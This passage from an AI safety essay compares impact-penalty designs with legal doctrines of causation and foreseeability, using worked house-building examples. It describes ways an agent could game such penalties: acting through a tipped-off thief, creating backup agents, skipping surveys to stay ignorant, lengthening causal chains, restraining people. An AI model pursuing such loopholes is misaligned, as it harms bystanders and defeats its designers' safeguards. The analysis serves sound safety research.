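Now suppose the variable is "the car is pink". The owners react to the colour, but the machines would replicate just as well if they were grey. If the agent's model keeps the machines on the car and changes only their colour, the owners are no longer surprised but the deaths still happen. The surprise is therefore exempt and the agent is penalised for the deaths, as it should be. The vaguer description does better here because it leaves out the machines, which the principal never asked for.

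That success is fragile, though. A car's colour is a property of its coat rather than something the coat causes, so "the car is not pink" could mean a coat of grey machines or no coat at all, and without a coat nobody dies. The agent could also connect the deaths to the colour by fitting the machines with a sensor that starts the copying once the car is pink. The deaths would then follow even from the vaguer goal. A vaguer description doesn't help with the collapse either, because "there is a house" is already about as vague as the goal can get, and the collapse still depends on there being a house.

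Dependence on description is a general problem. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, points out that many methods of causal inference give different results for the same system when the researcher chooses different variables. The same problem arises in deciding what an agent intended.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, adds that an intervention can be well defined for one effect and ambiguous for another. Making a car pink surprises its owner about as much whatever the coating, but the effect on bystanders depends on whether the coating replicates. This suggests a stricter rule that exempts an effect only if it follows no matter how the agent achieves the goal. The rule would rightly not exempt the deaths and the collapse. But it would not exempt the family's moving in either, because the agent could build the house and lock the door.

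### What most ways of succeeding would cause

To limit the exemption to typical effects, the designer needs an average, for each variable, over the ways of succeeding:

typical Y = Σ μ(w) · Y(w)

Here w ranges over the ways of achieving the goal, Y(w) is the outcome if the agent uses way w, and μ(w) is the weight on w, with the weights adding up to 1. The penalty measures how far the agent's plan departs from the typical outcome. Because the comparison world now contains a typical house, nobody has to specify which house it contains.

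Suppose μ puts almost all its weight on builders who buy timber, put up a sound house, let the occupants in and leave the neighbours alone. The plan the principal wanted now matches the typical outcome and scores about 10. Locking the door scores about 6, and building a house that collapses scores about 4. The rule exempts the timber and penalises the collapse, so it handles both of Taylor and colleagues' exceptions without anyone having to ask the operator. It also penalises the replicating paint, as long as μ gives that paint little weight.

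However, the result depends heavily on μ. Spirtes and Scheines mention putting a prior over the underlying variables as one remedy for total cholesterol. In their example, the chance of heart disease at a medium level is 0.45 if the two routes to that level are equally likely, but about 0.61 if they occur as often as in the example's population.

Counting every possible design equally would be a poor choice, because most designs for turning a car pink might well involve replicating machines. Body shops stock a limited number of pink paints, while every small change to a replicating machine counts as another design. Weighting designs by what people usually do gives sensible results for houses and cars, where there is a long record, but there is no such record for a general cure for cancer. A capable agent is likely to be most useful on tasks like this, which nobody has yet managed.

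Taylor and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with the quantilizer, another proposal in the same agenda. A quantilizer avoids extreme plans by choosing at random from, say, the top 1% of its possible actions, ranked by their chance of success. The "top 1%" depends on a measure over actions. They wanted a measure under which an action from the top 1% would probably do the job and an action drawn from the whole range would still be safe, and they described finding such a measure as the main problem with the idea.

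Even the right measure would not be enough in the nuclear power plant example. Suppose that most ways of shutting the plant down release 3 units of radioactivity. An agent that releases none is penalised for differing from the typical outcome by 3 units, so it can reduce its penalty by releasing some. The designer could remove this incentive by penalising only releases above the typical amount, but the agent would still have no reason to contain the usual 3 units.

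The designer could also withdraw the exemption and penalise every unit of radioactivity, but that relies on knowing that less radioactivity is better. If the agent treated recoveries from cancer in the same way, it would try to produce as few as possible. Radioactivity and recoveries are both typical consequences of the task, and the agent can't determine from their size or frequency which one it should keep low.

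### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the same mathematics to remove an agent's reasons for changing something, instead of exempting the change from a penalty. It starts from "delicate" parts of the world, for which a reward is hard to write and where deliberate influence can easily do harm. For example, a designer may not want a recommendation system to push a person's political beliefs in any direction, even a supposedly good one.

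Their method goes as follows:

1. The designer draws a causal graph and marks the delicate variables.
2. The designer picks a default action, and estimates how the delicate variables would develop if the agent took it.
3. In training, the agent's reward for each candidate action is calculated with the delicate variables set to those default values, whatever the action would really do to them.

The agent therefore gets credit only for effects on its reward that bypass the delicate variables, so it has nothing to gain by changing them. The technical term is that it has no "instrumental control incentive" over them. Farquhar and colleagues present this as generalising several earlier proposals, including one from 2016 by Jessica Taylor, who is also first author on the agenda with the house example.

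In their simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the designers mark the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as though the person were still on the path. Under this calculation, pushing the person doesn't open the short way, so the agent takes the long way.

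An impact penalty would prevent the push only if it exceeded the 9 points the agent stood to gain. The path-specific agent would not push the person in, however large the gain. But it does not try to keep the person out of the river. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. They thought this was often the right response, because the agent was adapting to a change it had not sought.

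An impact penalty covers accidents, because it applies to damage whether or not the damage helps the agent, but it also gives the agent a reason to interfere with the things the penalty measures. A path-specific objective removes that reason but does not cover accidents. Suppose an agent is building a house and the neighbour's property is delicate. The agent will not strip the neighbour's walls for timber, because it calculates as if the walls would stay up and yield none. If its truck leaks diesel over the neighbour's garden, however, the ruined garden plays no part in building the house, so the agent has no reason to repair the truck.

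The designer could combine the two by keeping the impact penalty and marking the family's occupancy as delicate. The agent would then calculate its penalty as if the family were still homeless, whatever it did with the door. Locking them out and letting them in would both score 9, the same tie that results from exempting follow-on effects.

The method is safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change them is unlikely to harm them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also tested an unstable case, a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Marking users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing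 accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some. An accurate system shows people the same topics repeatedly, which shifts their tastes whether or not the system is rewarded for the shift.

Researchers have applied the same approach to other problems. Shrivastava, Kawakami and Komiyama (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, choose between options, such as medical treatments, by the effect that bypasses unwanted intermediate steps, such as a fever. They note that no real intervention can generally reproduce this direct effect, so it measures which option is preferable but doesn't predict what the patient will experience. *MONA* (2025) applies a similar analysis of incentives to training in which an agent gets credit for each action's immediate result and for an overseer's approval. It proves that such an agent has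 no incentive to control later states, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. A builder trained this way would have no incentive to prevent the family from eventually moving in or to help them do so.

Path-specific objectives need an accurate causal graph, and data alone may not supply one. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives for the agent. Experiments generally cannot measure path-specific effects that unfold over more than one time step, though a designer can calculate them in a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues add that what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. In the house example, someone would have to decide in advance that the family's occupancy counts as delicate and that the diesel in the neighbour's garden does not.

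## Third view: draw the line where law draws proximate cause

Courts have long had to decide which consequences of an act a person must answer for. In the English-speaking legal tradition, they usually do this in two steps, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. A court first applies the but-for test by asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm without the defendant's act. If so, the defendant is usually not liable. If not, the court then asks whether the act was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the defendant to be liable.

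Impact penalties already contain a version of the but-for test, because an inaction baseline is the world as it would have been but for the agent. They lack anything like proximate cause. On the third view, a designer should add it, so that the penalty covers the agent's proximate effects but not its remote ones.

Lawyers need the second step because the but-for test counts too many things as causes. Moore describes an American case from 1859 in which a railway wrongly delayed a train, and a flood hit the train much later and much further down the line. The damage would not have happened without the delay, but few people would say the delay caused it.

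Proximate cause has no agreed definition. Courts require that the cause not be remote, that the harm not come about in a freakish way, or that the harm have been foreseeable, and these tests give different results in real cases. Two versions of proximate cause treat the limit as a matter of causation and leave out foreseeability.

Under the older test, a defendant is liable for whatever harm follows directly from the wrong. In *Re Polemis*, an English case of 1921, workers unloading a ship carelessly let a plank fall into the hold. The plank struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could reasonably have expected a falling plank to start a fire, but the court held the workers' employers liable because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness. English law kept this test until 1961, when judges replaced it with foreseeability.

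Almost any chain of causes has many links, so the directness test needs an account of what makes a chain indirect. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave one in a 1959 book. They thought people ordinarily treat only two kinds of event as causes and everything else as background. One is a free, informed and voluntary human act. The other is a coincidence, meaning an abnormal conjunction of natural events. Either can start a causal chain, and either breaks an earlier one.

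In Moore's example, a man sets a bomb beside a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will almost certainly kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger then relights it to enjoy the explosion, and the guard dies. Under the usual legal rules, the man who set the bomb did not legally cause the death, even though he foresaw exactly that kind of death. The result is the same if lightning relights the fuse. But an existing weakness, however rare, does not break the chain of causation, so someone who hits a person with an unusually thin skull is legally responsible for the death.

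### Why a designer might borrow the rule

A proximate-cause rule is attractive because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, everything an AI system does or fails to do physically alters the whole future, if only slightly. In their example, a system makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice partly for that reason. The election is so close that this vote decides it. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should not count as high-impact, and they propose counting only changes that someone could have predicted. Hart and Honoré's rule also excludes the breakfast, but because the voter's free choice comes between it and the result.

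Lawyers have the same difficulty. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) quotes a standard American textbook as saying that "the consequences of an act go forward to eternity". Courts still have to limit which of those consequences a person is liable for, and a designer who borrowed their rule would get one that judges have applied to many real disputes.

Nobody writing about impact penalties seems to have argued in full for borrowing proximate cause from law, so the case given here is a reconstruction. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the SafeLife grid worlds, acknowledged that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, but put both beyond its scope. In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, Ashton (2022) applies legal ideas to the side effects of algorithms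 and lists causation among the factors for deciding how culpable a side effect is. But he draws mainly on the law of intention and doesn't discuss what breaks a causal chain.

The rule keeps an inaction baseline but excludes from the penalty every change that a free, informed act or a coincidence separates from the agent. It does surprisingly well on the cases where the exemption for follow-on effects failed.

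| Change | What comes between the agent and the change | Does the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The family lives in the house | The family's choice to move in | No (right) |
| A parent finds work | The parent's and the employer's choices | No (right) |
| The badly built house collapses on the family | Only an uninformed choice to move in | Yes (right) |
| Replicating paint kills bystanders | Nothing | Yes (right) |
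| A nuclear plant releases radioactivity during shutdown | Nothing | Yes (right) |
| Owners are surprised that their cars are pink | Nothing, since surprise is not a voluntary act | Yes (wrong) |
| A vase taken off the conveyor belt stays whole | Nothing | Yes (wrong) |

A person's choice breaks the causal chain only if it is informed. When patients take a cancer drug knowing what it does, their choice breaks the chain between the agent and their recovery. The penalty therefore does not count the recovery, and the agent has no reason to kill people to keep the death rate constant. If the drug also contains a slow poison that nobody knows about, the patients' choice does not cover the poison, and the penalty counts the deaths it causes.

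Both wrong answers arise because the rule exempts benefits that reach people through their own decisions, but not benefits that the agent delivers itself. An agent that deflects an asteroid saves everyone on Earth without anyone else making a choice, so the penalty would include that entire difference. In the house example, the rule also leaves letting the family in tied with locking them out, as earlier exemptions did.

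### Doing nothing, and the meaning of danger

Law also gives the agent a reason to prevent damage it has set in motion, which a stepwise baseline failed to do in the open door and red light cases. People are generally not liable for failing to prevent a harm, but one exception Moore lists is for someone who created the danger. An agent that opened the front door would therefore have to close it before the wind knocked over the vase, and an agent that accelerated towards a crossing would have to brake. Taking a vase off a conveyor belt endangers nothing, so the agent would have no duty to put it back, and would cause the vase to break if it did. A court would also see no reason for the agent to take a customer's sushi, so the law gives the right answer in all four cases that divided the baselines.

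But something is a danger only if it could cause harm. When the agent finishes the house, the family starts to move in, which is another change the agent has set in motion and could still prevent by locking the door. A court would find no duty to lock it, because having a home does not harm the family. An agent with no concept of harm could not tell this case from the open door. If it had a duty to stop every change it had set in motion, it would lock the family out.

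Proximate cause as a whole rests on the same assumption. A court starts with an injury that someone complains of and decides who is responsible for it. Because nobody sues over a benefit, judges have not needed a rule for exempting benefits. They have long experience in limiting responsibility for harms, but a value-free penalty cannot distinguish harms from other effects.

### Clinginess, and getting others to do it

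The proximate-cause rule helps more with effects that pass through other people. Suppose a robot moves a vase while cleaning a table, and a visitor who would otherwise have ignored the vase decides to smash it. The vase would have stayed whole under the inaction baseline, so the robot is penalized for the breakage, say by 5 points. If holding the visitor's arm adds a penalty of only 2 points, the robot does better by holding it. An agent penalized for other people's reactions therefore has a reason to stop people from changing things, which researchers call clinginess. With many people around, the robot might get the lowest penalty by keeping all of them still.

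Under the intervening-act rule, the visitor's decision breaks the chain of causation. The robot loses no points when the vase breaks but would lose 2 for grabbing the visitor, so it leaves the visitor alone. The designer would have to use Hart and Honoré's version of the rule, though. In the stricter doctrine that Moore describes, the person who intervenes must usually have intended the harm or at least been reckless about it. A visitor who is so pleased with the clean kitchen that she repaints it has done nothing culpable, so the robot would still be penalized for the new colour and would still gain by hiding the brushes.

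The exemption lets the agent avoid the penalty by acting through other people. If the vase is in its way, it can arrange for the visitor to break it. Any penalty designed to leave people free to react involves this trade-off, and a designer would need some way to distinguish a person whom the agent forced at gunpoint from one who decided for herself.

In law, according to Moore, another person's act breaks the causal chain only if that person was not threatened, asleep, hypnotised, very young, insane or very drunk, and did not get the motive for the act from the defendant. A robot that threatened or bribed the visitor would therefore still be responsible for the vase.

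This rule still misses subtler methods that work through another person's free choice. Suppose the agent building the house mentions to a known thief that the neighbours are away. The thief, for his own reasons, strips their walls and sells the agent the timber cheaply. Because the thief acted freely and knew what he was doing, the agent is penalised 1 point for the timber and nothing for the walls. Similarly, an agent that could predict the voter well enough might serve apricots at breakfast in order to elect Alice, and it would not be penalised for the result because the voter still chose freely.

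Courts do not agree about such cases either. Abrams recounts a 2015 crash in which a driver using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed hit another car at 107 miles per hour. A trial court ruled that her illegal driving broke the causal chain between the app's design and the injury. The Georgia Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back to be decided partly on whether the company should have foreseen such a crash.

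When someone deliberately works through another person, lawyers can turn to other doctrines. A person who pays for a killing is an accomplice, whether or not he also counts as having caused the death. An old maxim also holds that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. Either doctrine would cover the agent that tipped off the thief, if someone could establish what the agent intended. But the maxim would be awkward in a penalty on all change. An agent that built the house so that the family could live in it would be penalized when they moved in, because it intended that result.

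A different problem arises if AI systems that the agent builds count as free actors, because the agent could then write a program to strip the neighbour's walls and disclaim responsibility for the result. Hart and Honoré's rule avoids this as it stands, since only human acts and coincidences break a causal chain. The law can also hold an employer responsible for an employee's wrongs, or an owner for what an animal or machine does, even if the employer or owner did not causally contribute, as John Gardner explains in his essay, also called *Causation in the Law*.

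But if no AI system can break the chain, clinginess returns wherever other people's AI systems react to what the agent does. The agent would be penalized for what a stranger's trading program did in response to its timber order, so it would gain by interfering with that program. A designer could instead hold the agent responsible for other AI systems only if it built or directs them. That seems the most promising fix, but it would need to cover an agent that persuades a person to build the system or alters a system somebody else built.

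### Two agents that would each have done it

The but-for test can also excuse an agent for harm it causes. Suppose two agents are each other's backup for the same task, and either one alone would build the house from the neighbour's walls. If the first agent did nothing, the second would take the walls and build the same house. Taking the walls therefore changes nothing relative to that baseline, and the first agent scores the full 10. Buying timber instead departs from the baseline by 1 for the timber and 5 for the walls left standing, so it scores 4, and the penalty favours the damage. An agent could create this situation itself by building its own backup during an earlier task.

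Armstrong and Levinstein noticed a related risk, that a series of low-impact systems might together have a large impact. They proposed making each system indifferent to whether the others exist. They called this a patch for one issue and said it did not rule out others.

Lawyers know this problem as overdetermination. Suppose two people separately start fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Neither fire was necessary, so under the but-for test neither caused the loss, which courts have found absurd. Many legal theorists prefer the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act causes a result if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient to produce that result. Each fire is a necessary part of a set that is sufficient without the other fire, so both are causes.

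The backup case differs slightly, because the second agent never acts. *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and Sartor, 2026) gives a closer example, in which A shoots a sleeping victim and B, not realising that the victim is dead, then shoots the body. Either shot would have been enough, but only A's shot killed the victim. Similarly, the first agent deprived the neighbour of a house by stripping the walls, regardless of what the backup was ready to do. If the penalty counts the changes that the agent caused under the NESS test, and the family's occupancy stays exempt, stripping the neighbour's house scores 5 and buying timber scores 9.

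The NESS test also covers damage that requires several agents. Pisano and colleagues model an English asbestos case in which a worker was exposed at three companies and any two exposures would have caused his cancer. No single exposure was necessary, but all three count as causes under the test. The same would apply to three agents that each released a supposedly harmless amount of some pollutant.

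This is the strongest reason to borrow from law, and a designer could adopt the NESS test without the rest of the doctrine. The second step would then matter more, because the test counts more things as causes. In Gardner's example, someone sells a gun to a killer who already had access to another. The sale made no difference to whether the victim died, but it passes the NESS test. An agent held responsible for every such contribution would have even more reason to interfere with other people.

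Lawyers also disagree about whether a defendant should pay for a loss that would have happened anyway. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, a railway's fire had merged with another of unknown origin. The court said the railway would escape liability if it could prove the other fire was natural. Moore reports that courts nearly always impose liability in such cases. Under the Wisconsin court's approach, the first agent's responsibility would depend on whether the backup's plan was wrongful, and a causal model does not contain that information.

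### Whether proximity is a fact

Many lawyers think that proximate cause was never about causation. The best-known statement of this view is Judge Andrews's dissent in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards had helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his parcel, which contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales further along the platform, and they injured Helen Palsgraf. The majority rejected her claim. Andrews would have allowed it, but he denied that any causal fact determines where liability ends. He wrote that, for reasons of convenience and public policy, "the law arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point", and he called this "practical politics".

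The American legal realists, who argued that judges' stated rules often conceal policy choices, took the same view. They could point to *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), which made a railway liable for the first house its sparks set alight but not for the houses to which the fire then spread. The declared purpose was to protect a young industry from ruinous claims. If the realists are right, an agent that used proximate cause would be applying judges' views about who should bear which losses. If a designer copied the rule in *Ryan*, the agent would be penalized only for the first house it set alight, even if the fire spread and destroyed a town.

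Moore replies that policy of this sort has no place in a legal system that aims at justice. If people deserve punishment or owe compensation for the harm they really caused, courts need to know what they caused. He also takes seriously the idea that causation comes in degrees and fades over a long chain. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for someone to be reading an encyclopedia entry today, but on this view his causal contribution has since faded to nothing. Gardner adds that even when the law chooses between kinds of causal contribution for policy reasons, the difference between them is still causal.

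A designer could make the penalty fade by reducing it a little at each causal link. But the agent could lengthen the chain to reduce its penalty. If each link takes off 10%, the penalty for damage of size 5 falls to about 0.6 after twenty links. The standard legal objection to remoteness tests is similar. A poisoner who mails sweets from California to a victim on the other side of the country is no less responsible because the victim is far away.

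Abrams defends a more exact notion of proximity, as a relation between two causes and an effect. If C influences E only through D, then D is closer to E than C is. Anyone with the causal graph can check this without judging what is fair. To assign liability, a court traces back from the injury to the nearest cause and goes further only if that cause does not "absorb" the responsibility. For example, someone who leaves a knife on a desk is a more remote cause of a stabbing than the person who picks it up and uses it. If the stabber is competent, the court stops there; otherwise, it may go on to whoever left the knife.

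This is a good answer to Andrews because it shows that part of proximate cause is objective. An agent with an accurate causal model could compute the ordering. But the ordering alone doesn't determine where the agent should stop, and Abrams accepts that the rules of absorption include normative considerations. The thief is closer to the neighbour's loss than the agent that tipped him off, and the family's decision to move in is closer to their occupancy than the agent that built the house. The two causal graphs have the same shape, but the designer wants to penalize the agent in only one case.

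### A program that applies the doctrine

Pisano and colleagues have written what they believe is the first computational model of legally relevant causation, and it shows fairly precisely which parts of the analysis a machine can do. One module applies the NESS test to the facts of a case and a set of causal rules. A second module treats any cause that passes as legally relevant unless one of three defences proposed by the legal scholar Richard Wright applies. The defences cover harm that would have happened anyway without any wrongdoing, superseding causes, and harms outside the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

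The program counts an event as a superseding cause only if it came after the defendant's act, was necessary for the harm and was highly unexpected. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway tank car derailed and spilled petrol into the streets. Three hours later a man named Duerr dropped or threw a match, and the vapour exploded. The court held that the railway would not be liable if he had thrown the match maliciously. The program classifies both the spill and the match as causes, and the match as a superseding cause that relieves the railway of responsibility.

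It reaches that conclusion because its users specified that the match was unexpected. Users also specify which conduct was wrongful and which harms were foreseeable. Whether a harm fell within the original risk is left to a further module that has not been written. The design is deliberate, so that lawyers from different legal systems can put in their own standards. Under Italian criminal law, for instance, they can replace the presumption with a requirement that the act normally produces such a result.

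An agent using this model to calculate its penalty would need those inputs for every change it might cause. It could perhaps use the probabilities in its own predictions to estimate how unexpected an event was, but not to determine whether the conduct was wrongful.

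## Fourth view: count only the effects that could be foreseen

On the fourth view, the penalty should count only the changes that someone could have foreseen when the agent acted. Since 1961, English judges have similarly limited liability for carelessness mainly by what the defendant should have foreseen, and no longer by how directly the harm followed. This limit might be easier to build than a rule about intervening acts, because an agent that plans ahead already makes forecasts.

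The new test came from the Privy Council's decision in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* after the ship involved. In October 1951 employees of the ship's charterers carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it spread to a wharf about 600 feet away where Morts Dock was refitting another vessel. Its works manager stopped all welding, asked the manager of the oil company's wharf whether it was safe to continue, and then let his men resume. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell from the wharf onto cotton waste lying on floating debris. The waste set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

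The trial judge found that the charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. Under *Re Polemis*, the case of the falling plank, this did not matter, because the fire was a direct result of the spill. The Privy Council, which heard the final appeal, rejected *Re Polemis*. It held that a careless person is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen, so the charterers were not liable in negligence for the fire.

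The judges' main objection was that *Re Polemis* made foresight the test of whether someone had been careless, but not of what he had to pay for. They wanted one standard for both. They thought earlier courts had nearly been led astray by "scholastic theories of causation and their ugly and barely intelligible jargon". They preferred cases like *Sharp v. Powell* (1872), in which a man washed a van in the street and the water ran towards a drain blocked by ice. The water froze, and a horse slipped on it and broke its leg. The court did not hold the man's employer liable, because there was no evidence that the employer knew the drain was blocked.

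Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, contains a more exact version. It limits a person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* describes a driver who carelessly backs into a parked Porsche. Its owner, a trauma surgeon, gets to the hospital late, and her patient dies in the care of a less experienced doctor. Backing up carelessly is wrongful because the driver may hit cars and people, so under section 29 he would have to pay for the damage to the Porsche but probably not for the death.

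The limit applies to the kind of harm but not to its extent. Under the thin-skull rule, a careless person must pay for a whole injury even if nobody could have expected it to be so bad. A penalty could copy this by counting every possible size of a foreseeable kind of damage. Suppose digging the foundations of the family's house has a 0.9 chance of cracking the neighbour's plaster, a change of size 1, and a 0.1 chance of bringing down part of his house, a change of size 41. With λ at 1, an agent that counts only the most likely outcome loses 1 point. An agent that weights both outcomes by their probability loses 0.9 + 4.1 = 5 points.

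### Butterfly effects

The best argument for penalizing only foreseeable effects comes from the weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences grow, and a truck driving to a building site today may affect whether a storm hits a distant city next year. Any plan will eventually move almost every molecule of air from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. A penalty that counts how many things the agent changes, foreseeable or not, would therefore be at its maximum for every plan.

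If the maximum is 100 in the house example, every plan that builds the house scores 10 − 100λ, whether the agent buys timber or strips the neighbour's walls. If λ is above 0.1, the agent does nothing. If λ is below 0.1, the agent builds, but the penalty gives it no reason to spare the neighbour. It could also steer a storm towards someone without increasing the penalty, which is already at its maximum.

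Testing might not reveal the problem. A weak agent with a simple model of the building site foresees only a few of its own effects, so the penalty works. A more capable agent may work out that it disturbs everything, and then the penalty no longer distinguishes between plans.

A designer can avoid this by comparing forecasts instead of outcomes. For any event Y, let

d_F(Y) = | P_F(Y given the plan) − P_F(Y given inaction) |

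where P_F is the probability that a forecaster F assigns to Y, using what F knows when the agent acts. Suppose the storm has a 0.1 chance of hitting the city on a particular day next year whatever the agent does, but driving the truck in effect draws the weather again at random. The two worlds then differ over the storm in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, and a penalty on actual differences would count all of these. The forecast is 0.1 either way, so d_F is 0. If the agent seeds clouds and raises the chance to 0.9, d_F is 0.8 and the agent loses points.

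This view also handles some cases that the intervening-act rule got wrong. When the breakfast in Armstrong and Levinstein's example swings an election by accident, the agent is not penalised, because nobody could have predicted the vote. If the agent serves apricots because it expects them to get Alice elected, its forecasts for the two worlds differ and it is penalised. An agent that tips off a thief is likewise penalised for the damage to the neighbour's walls if it expects the theft, however freely the thief acts. But clinginess returns. A robot that can predict that a visitor will smash the vase is penalised for the breakage, so it may again do better by holding the visitor's arm.

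### The family and the neighbour

The penalty needs to separate the purpose of a task from its by-products, but foreseeability only separates expected effects from accidents. Anyone can predict that a homeless family will move into a house built for them, and that a neighbour will lose his home if the agent strips it. If the predicted probability of each event rises from about 0 to about 1, the penalty counts both changes in full, so the original plans keep their scores and the agent still locks the door.

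If anything, this filter tends to exempt side effects and penalize intended ones. An agent chooses a plan because it predicts that the plan will achieve something, so the intended effects are often the ones it foresees best. It is more likely to miss an effect such as the foundations blocking an unmapped drain, in which case the penalty would leave out the blocked drain but still count the intended effect on the family.

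Section 29 seems to do better. Nobody would call building a house careless because a family might move in, so the family's occupancy is not one of the risks that made the conduct wrongful, whereas the neighbour's loss is. But this version works only if the agent can already tell which conduct is careless. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American juries decide this by considering how likely an injury was, how severe it would be and what precautions the defendant could have taken. An agent can estimate how likely any change is, but it needs information about what people value to know whether the change is an injury and how severe it is.

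A designer could still combine foreseeability with another exemption. Comparing forecasts would remove the butterfly effects from any of the penalties considered so far, and the designer would then need the other exemption to handle the family.

### How an agent can gain by not looking

The formula does not specify the forecaster F. The obvious choice is the agent itself, but then the agent's ignorance can excuse the harm it does. For example, it might avoid a penalty for releasing a poison because it did not know who would be hurt.

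Suppose the poison will kill exactly one of a town's 1,000 residents, and the agent can't tell which. Each resident's chance of dying rises by 0.001. If the designer has told the agent to ignore changes in probability below 0.01, on the ground that such effects aren't foreseeable, the penalty counts none of these increases, although one death is certain. In law, a defendant can foresee a kind of harm without knowing who the victim will be. Adding a variable for the total number of deaths in the town would fix this case, but the designer would need to include the right totals for every kind of damage that might be spread thinly over many people.

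A cut-off also gives the agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose digging has a 0.2 chance of bringing down the neighbour's wall, a change of size 5, and a soil survey would show whether the wall would fall. Without a cut-off, an agent that digs without the survey expects to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. If it pays for the survey and digs regardless, it still expects to lose 1 point, because it loses 5 points a fifth of the time. The survey is therefore worth having if it is cheap, since the agent can change its plan if it learns that the wall would fall.

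Now suppose the penalty ignores any risk below 0.25. An agent that digs without commissioning the survey loses no points. If it commissions the survey, it has a 0.2 chance of learning something that will force it either to lose 5 points or to adopt a more expensive plan, so it does better to skip the survey.

So the designer should avoid cut-offs where possible. That may be difficult, because a learned model makes small errors about millions of variables, and without a cut-off those errors could add up to a large penalty for harmless plans. Removing the cut-off also doesn't address effects missing from the agent's model. An agent that can choose which parts of the world to model in detail could leave out the parts where it expects to incur penalties.

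### Foresight that grows

If the penalty is based on the agent's own forecasts, it also changes as the agent improves. A strong agent may receive a large penalty for a plan that would earn a weak agent none, even though the consequences are the same. This is partly desirable, because an agent that can foresee more damage ought to avoid more of it.

But the stronger agent also foresees more of the benefits. Suppose the weaker agent predicts only that the family will move in, while the stronger one also predicts that a parent will find work and a child will get into a better school, each a change of size 1. The score for the lived-in house falls from 5 to 3, while the locked house still scores 9. The stronger agent therefore has more incentive to lock the door, and a designer who tuned λ on the weaker agent would not have seen this difference.

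As the agent's forecasts improved, the penalty would also start to include butterfly effects again. A perfect forecaster would assign every event a probability of 0 or 1, so comparing its forecasts would amount to comparing the actual outcomes. No agent will predict next year's weather perfectly, but a better forecaster would be penalized for more of the disturbances that the formula was supposed to ignore.

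### Whose foresight should count

Lawyers reply to both problems that courts do not simply accept a careless person's account of what he foresaw. The Privy Council quoted Lord Macmillan's remark, from a 1943 case, that the judge must decide what a reasonable person would have had in mind, and therefore what the defendant ought to have foreseen. For example, a driver who shuts his eyes cannot escape liability by saying he did not see the pedestrian.

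The designer of an impact penalty could make F a separate forecaster that the agent does not control. Skipping the soil survey would then not lower the agent's penalty if a reasonable builder would have commissioned one and F's forecast took that into account. The designer could also keep F fixed while the agent improved, so that the same plan always received the same penalty.

It is less clear who the reasonable observer of an AI agent should be. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people should not be expected to foresee what AI systems will do. Foreseeability in law relies on people's ability to imagine how other people will behave, and AI systems fail in ways that no person would. For instance, one image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in it. In another case, Anthropic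 put its model Claude in charge of a vending machine, and Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes.

The observer's task is a bit easier in an impact penalty, because the designer can tell F the agent's plan and ask only for its consequences. An ordinary person could predict what will happen if the agent strips the neighbour's walls. But she could not predict the effects of a new drug or a million lines of code, and people are likely to want capable agents for that kind of work. If F were an ordinary person, the penalty would leave out the effects of a new poison that only the agent understood.

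Courts also consider what the defendant actually knew, which suggests using whichever forecast shows the larger change:

d(Y) = max( d_agent(Y), d_observer(Y) )

The new poison now counts if the agent knows what it does. The agent can't use ignorance to bring its penalty below the observer's figure, but it can still gain by not looking into anything the observer would miss. To remove that incentive, the observer would have to foresee at least as much as the agent could. Another AI system might manage this for a weak agent, but there might be no such observer for the most capable agent in existence.

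### What developers could have foreseen

Legal writers on AI have mostly focused on what the developer could foresee, because the defendant in a lawsuit is usually a company, not the agent. Abungu imagines a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this error, which arose from how the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data. In states where judges examine the details of a case before deciding whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care, the case might end before it reached a jury.

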